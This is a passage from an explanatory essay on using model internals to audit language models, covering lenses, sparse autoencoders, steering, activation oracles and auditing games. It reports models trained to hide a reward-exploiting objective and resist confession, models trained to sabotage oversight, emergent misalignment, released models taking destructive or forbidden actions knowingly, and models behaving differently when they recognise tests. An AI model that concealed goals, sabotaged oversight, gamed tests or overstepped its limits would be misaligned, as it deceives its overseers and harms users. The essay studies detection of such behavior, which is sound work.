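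The logit lens relies on middle layers representing words in the same way as the last layer, and its output is often unreadable in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in h shifts the final list at the same token and at later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens becomes softmax(W · norm(J h)). The words at the top of its list are those that h tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. In one example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had internally flagged suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions.

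The new lens is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. No single token means "changed bank details", so an auditor of the invoice agent would have to work from words like "fraud" or "new" and guess what they referred to.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and lenses look for concepts that the auditor, or the vocabulary, has supplied in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns its own list of features from a large sample of activations. It encodes h as a list of feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild h from them:

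f = ReLU(A h + a), ĥ = D f + d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and training usually keeps these columns at length 1. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. With λ = 0.1, an encoding that uses five features at strength 2 and leaves a squared error of 0.3 has a loss of 1.3. Forty features at strength 1 might reduce the error to 0.05, but the loss would be 4.05. Training therefore favors encodings with few active features, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

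A person or a language model reads the texts on which an autoencoder feature is strongest and proposes a label for it. A feature labeled "changed bank details" might respond to any announcement of a change, including a new phone number. The autoencoder may also have no feature for the concept that matters, and because it never rebuilds the activation exactly, some of the information in h is missing from the features.

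### Whether neurons mix concepts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly because a network's own neurons are hard to interpret. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is possible if few concepts are active at once, because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other but far more that are nearly at right angles.

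In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view. The new estimate comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be a single concept that grew during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

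Other groups have found support for using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token through only some of its components, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is probably easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some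 neurons mix concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and Saint John. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the earlier and newer work partly measured different things.

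A person is also unlikely to be able to read a whole computation neuron by neuron, because so many neurons are involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one permanently active component untouched, and that counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. These counts do not show whether each neuron has one job. They also cover everything the model needs to predict a token, and a single decision may depend on far fewer neurons.

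Auditors need to know how well neurons work as tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples but better than keyword search, and that they steer behavior about as well as trained methods. The standard view that neurons are too tangled to interpret now looks wrong for recent models, but the evidence doesn't establish that neurons can replace the other tools.

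### Steering and suppression

To change behavior through the activations, an auditor needs a direction and a size. The most common way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = (average of h over examples with the concept) − (average of h over examples without it).

During a run, the auditor replaces h with h + αv at chosen tokens, where α sets the strength. A positive α adds the concept and a negative one takes it away. To suppress a concept more precisely, the auditor can reset only the part of h that lies along it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the usual value of h · u when the concept is absent, the new activation is

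h′ = h − (h · u − m) u.

This leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

The vector v contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, so it can include an unwanted concept for the same reason that a probe can. The size of the added vector also affects the result. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, added a vector for "pirate" to a model's activations. At a strength of 0.15 the text barely changed, at 0.5 it had fully shifted, and at 1.0 the model wrote only a string of fours. A payment agent in that last state would stop misdirecting money only because it had stopped working. Auditors should therefore check that the model still does ordinary tasks, and compare the result with that of adding a random vector of the same size.

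### Suppressing "changed bank details"

Suppose an auditor of the invoice agent finds a feature that is strong when an invoice announces new bank details. Its strength, h · u, averages 6 on such invoices and 1 on others. The auditor checks that a new phone number does not activate it, and then runs the agent on 100 forged invoices in each of two simulated situations. The results are invented, but they show how the test works:

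| Situation | Feature strength | Payments, no change | Payments, feature reset to 1 | Payments, random direction changed equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register responds | 6 | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| Register silent, bill due today | 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A probe would give the same reading in both rows, because the information that the details have changed is present in each. When the register responds, the agent normally refuses to pay, but suppressing the feature makes it pay 70 times. The refusal therefore depends on the feature, at least in most runs. When the register is silent and the bill is due, the agent pays whether the feature is there or not. In that case the network has the information, but something keeps it from stopping the payment.

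That still leaves open whether the agent treats no response from the register as approval or gives the deadline more weight than the suspicious account. The auditor could raise the feature's strength from 6 to 9, if some real invoices reach that level. This stronger warning should stop some payments if the deadline is outweighing it, but should make little difference if the agent treats the account as approved. Tampered training data is easier to test for from outside the model, by replacing the fraudster's account number with another and seeing whether the agent still pays.

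Finding no change calls for more caution than finding a change, because the network may carry the same information along several routes, so that suppressing one leaves the behavior intact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If resetting the feature had produced no payments in the first row, the auditor could not have concluded that the agent ignores changed bank details.

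### Answers in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. (It is unrelated to the oracle that decides whether a test run failed.) Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Some asked about the target's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

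h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The auditor can then ask, in plain English, whether the model is hiding something.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the target gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. For secret instructions hidden in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, a method that needs no access to internals did better than the oracle. This method has the model complete a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is". They also warn that their oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

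Oracles can also succeed without revealing anything that was not already in the text. They are good at reconstructing nearby words from activations, so they may recover the text and comment on that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat such methods on a common set of tests. Jakkli and colleagues checked for this problem using 54 snippets that appeared word for word both in runs where the model had all the facts it needed for a problem and in runs where a fact was missing. An oracle that read the model's state should have answered differently in the two cases, but the oracle they tested gave the same answer for 53 of the 54 snippets. They also rated about half of the answers in another test as vague or generic.

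On a test for answers biased by the user's opinion, their oracle scored 0.60 and a linear probe scored 0.77. The score is the chance that the method ranks a biased case above an unbiased one, so 0.5 is guessing. The comparison is weak because the test had only 20 prompts and the probe was scored on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some poor results come from the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On a similar task, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, but it scored 0.83 when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

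Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly by using better questions, and raised the average score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Extra training on narrow tasks was still not enough to beat simple linear probes. A simple safeguard is to ask ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. The choice of starting model also matters. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built on top of a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's own secret.

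In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a describer without questions and answers. One model turns an activation h into a paragraph, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone, producing ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle instead of a list of features. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The paragraphs often contain false details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the input text. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated over neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

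The second model also lets researchers test a description by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the internal state from each version, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, they asked for an odd number while the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave many more odd numbers than it did when steered with a random vector. The edited text contained no numbers to copy, so this is good evidence that the description had captured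 something the model's choice depended on.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If a company customizes a model by training it further on its own data, an auditor can compare the two versions. One method runs both on the same text and subtracts the original's internal states from the customized version's, d = h(after) − h(before), which removes much of what the text contributes. Karvonen and colleagues gave these differences to their oracle for six models trained on risky advice about money, extreme sports or medicine. The oracle scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as an earlier tool designed for the purpose and slightly better than methods that use only outputs. A score of 2 means the auditor learned the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the customized model.

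Another approach compares the two versions' responses without examining their internal states. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 1,000 real user requests and tried two ways of finding differences between them. The simpler method has a language model list the differences in each pair of responses, then groups similar differences and summarizes each group. The specialized method runs the responses through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and picks the features whose frequency differs most between the two versions.

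The differences that the two methods proposed held up about equally well on 500 new requests, but the plain method's findings were usually easier to use. For example, it reported that a new version of Gemini used more tables, while the autoencoder reported more vertical bars and hyphens. With a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the plain method detected that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. An auditor who has only a model's outputs gains little from the autoencoder.

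Both methods missed the hidden behavior in a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in its responses, so comparing those responses could not have revealed it. Karvonen and colleagues used models from the same collection. One version of their oracle identified the assumed gender 91% of the time, although the next-best training setting gave only 65%. But they asked the oracle about gender directly, which an auditor would do only after suspecting the answer.

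## Audits that used internals to diagnose misbehavior

An auditor of a new model usually starts without such a suspicion, so a harder test of these tools is whether they can help someone find a fault that nobody has described. Since 2025, researchers have run this test on models with planted faults and on models that companies were about to release.

### Why look inside

Advocates of explanation hope to find a disposition without having to find its trigger. Suppose the invoice agent misdirects payments because its network treats the lack of a reply from the register as approval. The network makes this mistake whenever the register doesn't reply and the bill is due that day, even if the invoice is genuine. This happens once in 10,000 runs. A misdirected payment also requires a forged invoice, so it happens only once in a million runs. An auditor who could read "account approved" in the activations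 when the register hadn't replied would see the fault a hundred times as often as a tester who waits for a wrong payment.

Knowing the cause of a misbehavior can also reveal cases that nobody tested, such as the invoice agent's other checks that might time out. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) likewise say they want to diagnose misbehavior that is too rare to elicit by prompting, or of a kind that nobody foresaw.

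Examining a model's internals meets that goal only if it reveals a fault before testing does. An auditor who examines the internals after seeing an agent make a bad payment may learn why it happened, but did not find the payment that way.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). For the fault, they trained a chatbot to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it, and to hide that it was doing so. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models can have biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong.

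*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of that training. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases. They then trained it on examples of biased answers and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and conceal its objective. Finally, they trained it to resist questions meant to make it confess. The model also exploited five biases that the researchers had left out of the examples and rewards, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just the individual biases it was trained to exploit.

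Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and could search its training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not identify the objective.

The result shows that access helped, but not how much of the help came from internals and how much from data, because every winning team had both. A team that noticed chocolate turning up in odd recipes could search the data for chocolate and find a document explaining why. The internal tools also depended on the data. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the synthetic documents, so some of its features were likely to match them.

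The model's outputs could still provide clues, even though the fourth team failed. In a separate test, Marks and colleagues had the model complete a third-person text about an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes, which broke off at "The root cause of these behaviors is that". About 11.4% of the completions revealed something about reward-model biases. At that rate, ten completions have a 70% chance of containing at least one such clue. The method requires an interface that accepts text outside the usual chat format, and the auditor must first notice the chocolate, which was visible in ordinary answers. The objective behind the chocolate was hidden, and internals and data both helped to expose it.

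### A model that stopped confessing

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. At each stage of training, they had Claude interrogate the model in 100 separate attempts. Before the third stage, Claude often got the model to reveal its objective. Afterward, the success rate fell to nearly zero, even when the researchers told Claude the objective or let Claude write the opening words of the model's reply. The third-person method also stopped working.

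The researchers next applied a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. They summed each feature's activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts from the second stage of training, and examined the 20 strongest features. One of these was also active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by giving a country's population in parentheses, adding needless decimals to whole numbers, recommending movies or urging users to vote. The feature therefore connected habits that look unrelated in the outputs, and it was still present after training had removed nearly all the confessions.

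This result is encouraging, but Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret when they recognized the feature. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and somewhat to writing about machine learning, so an auditor without the synthetic documents might have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team win the game. The evidence is also only correlational.

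A small follow-up on the same data, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, shows how easily an auditor could miss such a signal. The features distinguished answers that concealed the objective from answers that confessed it, but only when measured on the assistant's answers alone. Averaging over the whole conversation hid the difference. Some of the features also reflected wording patterns that Llama already had and that the deceptive training only strengthened.

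### Automated investigators

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Language-model agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic researchers gave them the original game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Their investigator agent could talk to the target model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. It identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions.

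The agent's main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. The researchers therefore ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic's announcement on social media gives only the 42% figure. Four independent agents, each with a 13% success rate, could achieve about the same result, since at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If the researchers pooled more than four, either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the outer loop sometimes failed to recognize a correct answer.

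In one published example, the agent first used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target. An auditor can work this way even when the internal evidence is ambiguous, because checking a wrong guess takes only a few conversations.

Repeated attempts also let researchers compare results with and without a given tool, which was not possible with four human teams. The Anthropic researchers concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were both key to winning. This is better evidence that access to internals helps than the human game provides, but it still comes from only one model. The researchers had also used that model while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on others. An outside auditor without the training data could not use semantic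 search.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for any concerning behavior. It found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted in a different set of models, although a person had to review many suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4 also drew on this agent's findings, including Claude's tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. The two agents' scores are not comparable, because the planted behaviors differed and only the investigator faced a model trained to keep a secret. To compare tools more fairly, Anthropic later built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors.

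*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a more direct test of Anthropic's release audits. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, correctly identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, so the test provides little evidence about whether the audits would catch a model that conceals its sabotage. The test was also small, and zero false alarms on two benign models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

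### Persona features

The OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues began with emergent misalignment, a behavior that testing had already found. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on incorrect advice about health, law or mathematics had similar effects.

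To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most on 44 prompts likely to bring out the misbehavior. They then added each feature to the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misbehavior. For the best candidates, they adjusted the strength of the addition so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding any one of ten features made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehavior in the badly trained models.

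The most effective feature was one that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards), particularly those that tell the model to play a role. Adding the feature to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

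Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining data, including immoral ones. Later training on bad car advice strengthens an immoral character because doing so makes such advice more likely. That character has other habits, so the model also begins to recommend crimes. This hypothesis would explain why training on one kind of bad advice leads to other misbehavior, which a list of bad answers would not. The models' outputs also gave some evidence for it, since reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

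The explanation is incomplete. Adding the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns.

A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), supports the general idea. In four open models, bad training strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adding single features to well-behaved models produced misbehavior in up to 62% of answers, and subtracting them from misaligned models brought those models nearly back to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents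 for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

One weakness of such studies is that a direction taken from a misaligned model might be a by-product of its bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any bad training. It also compares changes along these directions with changes along random ones. These checks and the steering results make it likely that the bad training draws on something the model already contains.

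#### A warning before the tests

Part of the OpenAI study comes closer to detecting a fault from internals before it shows in behavior. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions, then checked both the toxic persona feature and the model's answers. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the measured rate of misbehavior was still zero. Misbehavior appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code.

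The feature therefore gave the earlier warning, but the researchers had picked it by studying models that were already clearly misbehaving. The result shows that the feature responds to contamination that, in larger amounts, would cause misbehavior, but it does not prove that the model with 5% bad data was dangerous. A company that monitored the feature might catch such contamination early, though it would need to know how often harmless changes in training also raise the feature's activation.

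In another experiment, the feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A feature chosen to detect one kind of misbehavior can therefore also be a sign of a different kind.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find the important features without the 44 revealing prompts. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose, using only the text from the narrow training, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were in the top 100. An auditor could read through 100 features and might well find these four suspicious. But testing whether a feature causes harm requires knowing which harm to measure, and Wang and colleagues do not know how this test would work for an unforeseen behavior.

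They acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. The misbehavior was common and simple to grade, and the additional training was brief and narrow, so the harmful change was probably one of the largest inside the model. The repair was also simple and did not involve the features. After 35 training steps of four correct code examples each, the rate of misbehavior fell to 0.1%.

### Models released in 2026

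Developers describe a new model and its safety tests in a system card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to an output) as practical tools for investigating behavior. Anthropic's later cards use internals more.

Anthropic published a wide-ranging alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that assessment, features for rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model took forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The diagnosis started from the forbidden actions, and internals added information about them that the written reasoning lacked.

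Whether the network represents an action as a violation affects the remedy. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster by mistake, the company should improve its checks. If the network represents the payment as a violation and the agent makes it anyway, better checks may not help. But a "concealment" feature can also be active merely because the situation involves concealment, such as when an agent is reading about a fraud. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to suppress the feature and see whether the action changes.

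In one case from the same assessment, internals did not reveal the problem first. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for testing by a group that included interpretability researchers. The group ran about 12 lines of investigation in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviors. A day is a short time for such work, so the failure is stronger evidence about hurried audits than about what internals can reveal.

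The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports using internals to interpret known behavior. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic judged the model's overall behavior roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

By November, Anthropic was using model internals to review whole sets of test transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioral audit, and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10. For evaluation awareness, a score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test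 to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This is the best example from a released model of using internals to look for something that outputs may omit. But cheema points out that the card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of all transcripts and recognized the test in 43% of them. If recognition prevented all misbehavior in those transcripts, the rate in the other 57% would be 3.5%. If recognition instead caused all the misbehavior, because the model was playing along with an obviously made-up story, the rate in the other 57% would be zero. Both directions are plausible, since GPT-5.5 behaved better in the more realistic audits described earlier and Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse. Researchers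 can measure the effect by suppressing the recognition and running the test again.

### Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study of activation oracles by Jakkli and colleagues, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Nanda was answering a view that he had once held himself. According to that view, a capable deceiver can produce whatever outputs people want to see, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation, so safety has to rest on internals. Nanda's argument runs roughly as follows:

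1. Behavioral tests are unreliable against a capable deceiver, because it may recognize a test and pretend to obey.
2. Interpretability has problems that look just as hard to solve. Its tools make errors, and networks may store many concepts on top of one another.
3. Clearing a model means proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may simply have missed it.
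4. People rarely achieve very high confidence about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.
5. So neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people, unless there is a major breakthrough.

Nanda loosely suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The argument does not depend on models disguising their internal states, though that would make matters worse. Nanda is unsure how far the argument would hold if many AI systems were doing the research.

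Cammarata and others found evidence that neurons are less tangled than researchers had believed, which weakens part of the second premise. But the tools still make errors, and understanding individual neurons isn't enough to understand the whole model.

Another reply to the same premise is that laboratory comparisons overstate how well behavioral methods work. Companies put great effort into making a product's outputs seem friendly, while researchers who build a test model usually put much less into polishing what it says. Outputs may therefore be a worse guide in real products than in experiments, which would make internals more useful by comparison. The Llama replication fits this reply, because training the model not to confess nearly eliminated confessions while a feature tied to the hidden objective stayed active. But nobody had trained the model to suppress that feature, and a developer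 who did so might lose that signal too.

One reader responded to the third premise by proposing that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only what they understood, without having to find the deceptive part. Another objected that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they addressed. Deciding what counts as understood is also difficult, because even if a list of sparse autoencoder features rebuilds an activation accurately, the exact strengths of those features could carry information that their labels omit.

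Other critics go further than Nanda. One argued that after finding a deceptive model, a developer may also need to convince other people that it is deceptive, or to use it safely anyway. Internals do not obviously help with either task. A regulator would probably find a recording of the invoice agent paying a fraudster more persuasive than a graph of its features.

Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one source of evidence among several, though probably not as the first choice for early powerful systems, where reading a model's written reasoning may be easier. Its value depends on its errors differing from those of the other methods. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of dangerous models pass both. But the internal check adds nothing if it misses every model that the behavioral tests miss,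 because 10% still pass both.

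## Which approach finds very rare failures

Nobody knows all the faults in released models, so it is hard to measure how much the errors of behavioral tests and internal checks overlap there. Researchers have compared the two approaches directly on a smaller task, estimating the probability that a language model produces a particular rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the comparison that later work has followed, using models small enough that they could measure the true probabilities by brute force.

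The methods in this comparison that use the network's internals calculate a probability from its activations without identifying a mechanism. The results therefore show whether activations contain usable information about failures that no test has produced, but not whether a person could have explained those failures.

### A comparison with known answers

Wu and Hilton used one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each model read a short string of random tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal digits, Spanish words or Python code ending in a colon. The model always chose the highest-scoring next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a given target token.

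To get reference probabilities for checking each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. In that many random runs, the most common target would appear 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

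They scored each estimate with the formula

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1,

where p is the true probability and e is the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70.

### One method of each kind

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token. It uses importance sampling, as in the tests on cars, and draws inputs from the distribution

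q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T),

where p(x) is the original probability of input x, M(x) is the score that the model gives the target token, and T controls how strongly the search favors high scores. With T = 1, an input that raises the target's score by 3 becomes about 20 times as common relative to other inputs. The score supplies the near misses that a search needs, because it rises before the target becomes the model's top choice.

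The tester can't draw from q directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks one position in the input and uses the model's gradient to propose a replacement token likely to raise the target's score. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input about as often as sampling from q would. The importance weights p(x)/q(x) turn the visited inputs into an estimate.

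Quadratic Logit Decomposition never looks for an input that produces the target. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the activation just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It rescales these activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and splits each one into two parts, u = a + b. Part a lies along a single direction, which points to the nearest activation that would produce the target, and part b is everything else. The method then combines every a with every b:

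estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n².

With 65,536 real activations, this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones. A company could do something similar with its invoice records. Suppose that, of 1,000 invoices, ten were forged and ten arrived while the register was not responding, but none was both. Pairing every invoice's sender with every invoice's register status gives a million combinations, of which 10 × 10 have both problems, or one in 10,000. This estimate assumes that the two problems are independent, so it would be too low if fraudsters attacked the register on the day they sent their forgeries.

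The method saves the most samples when both parts contribute equally to the rare output. It then needs roughly 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, where p is the probability of the output. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the output depends on only one part, the method saves no samples.

### Search won the first comparison

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. It includes a simpler search that treats each position in the input separately.

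| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed guess for every target (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Simpler search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both searches beat the activation method on average, and all three beat plain sampling. As the models grew from one layer to four, the activation method's advantage over a fixed guess fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the Metropolis–Hastings search's advantage rose from 0.94 to 1.15. Three tiny models are too few to establish a trend, but the decline is a bad sign for the activation method. More samples didn't solve the problem, because the two parts of an activation are not really independent. The method's results varied a lot by distribution, though, and on Spanish text in the four-layer model it beat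 the Metropolis–Hastings search, 1.77 to 2.19.

One step in the scoring favored methods that often returned zero. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. This turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Someone testing a real agent wouldn't know the true probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment.

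### Why not just search

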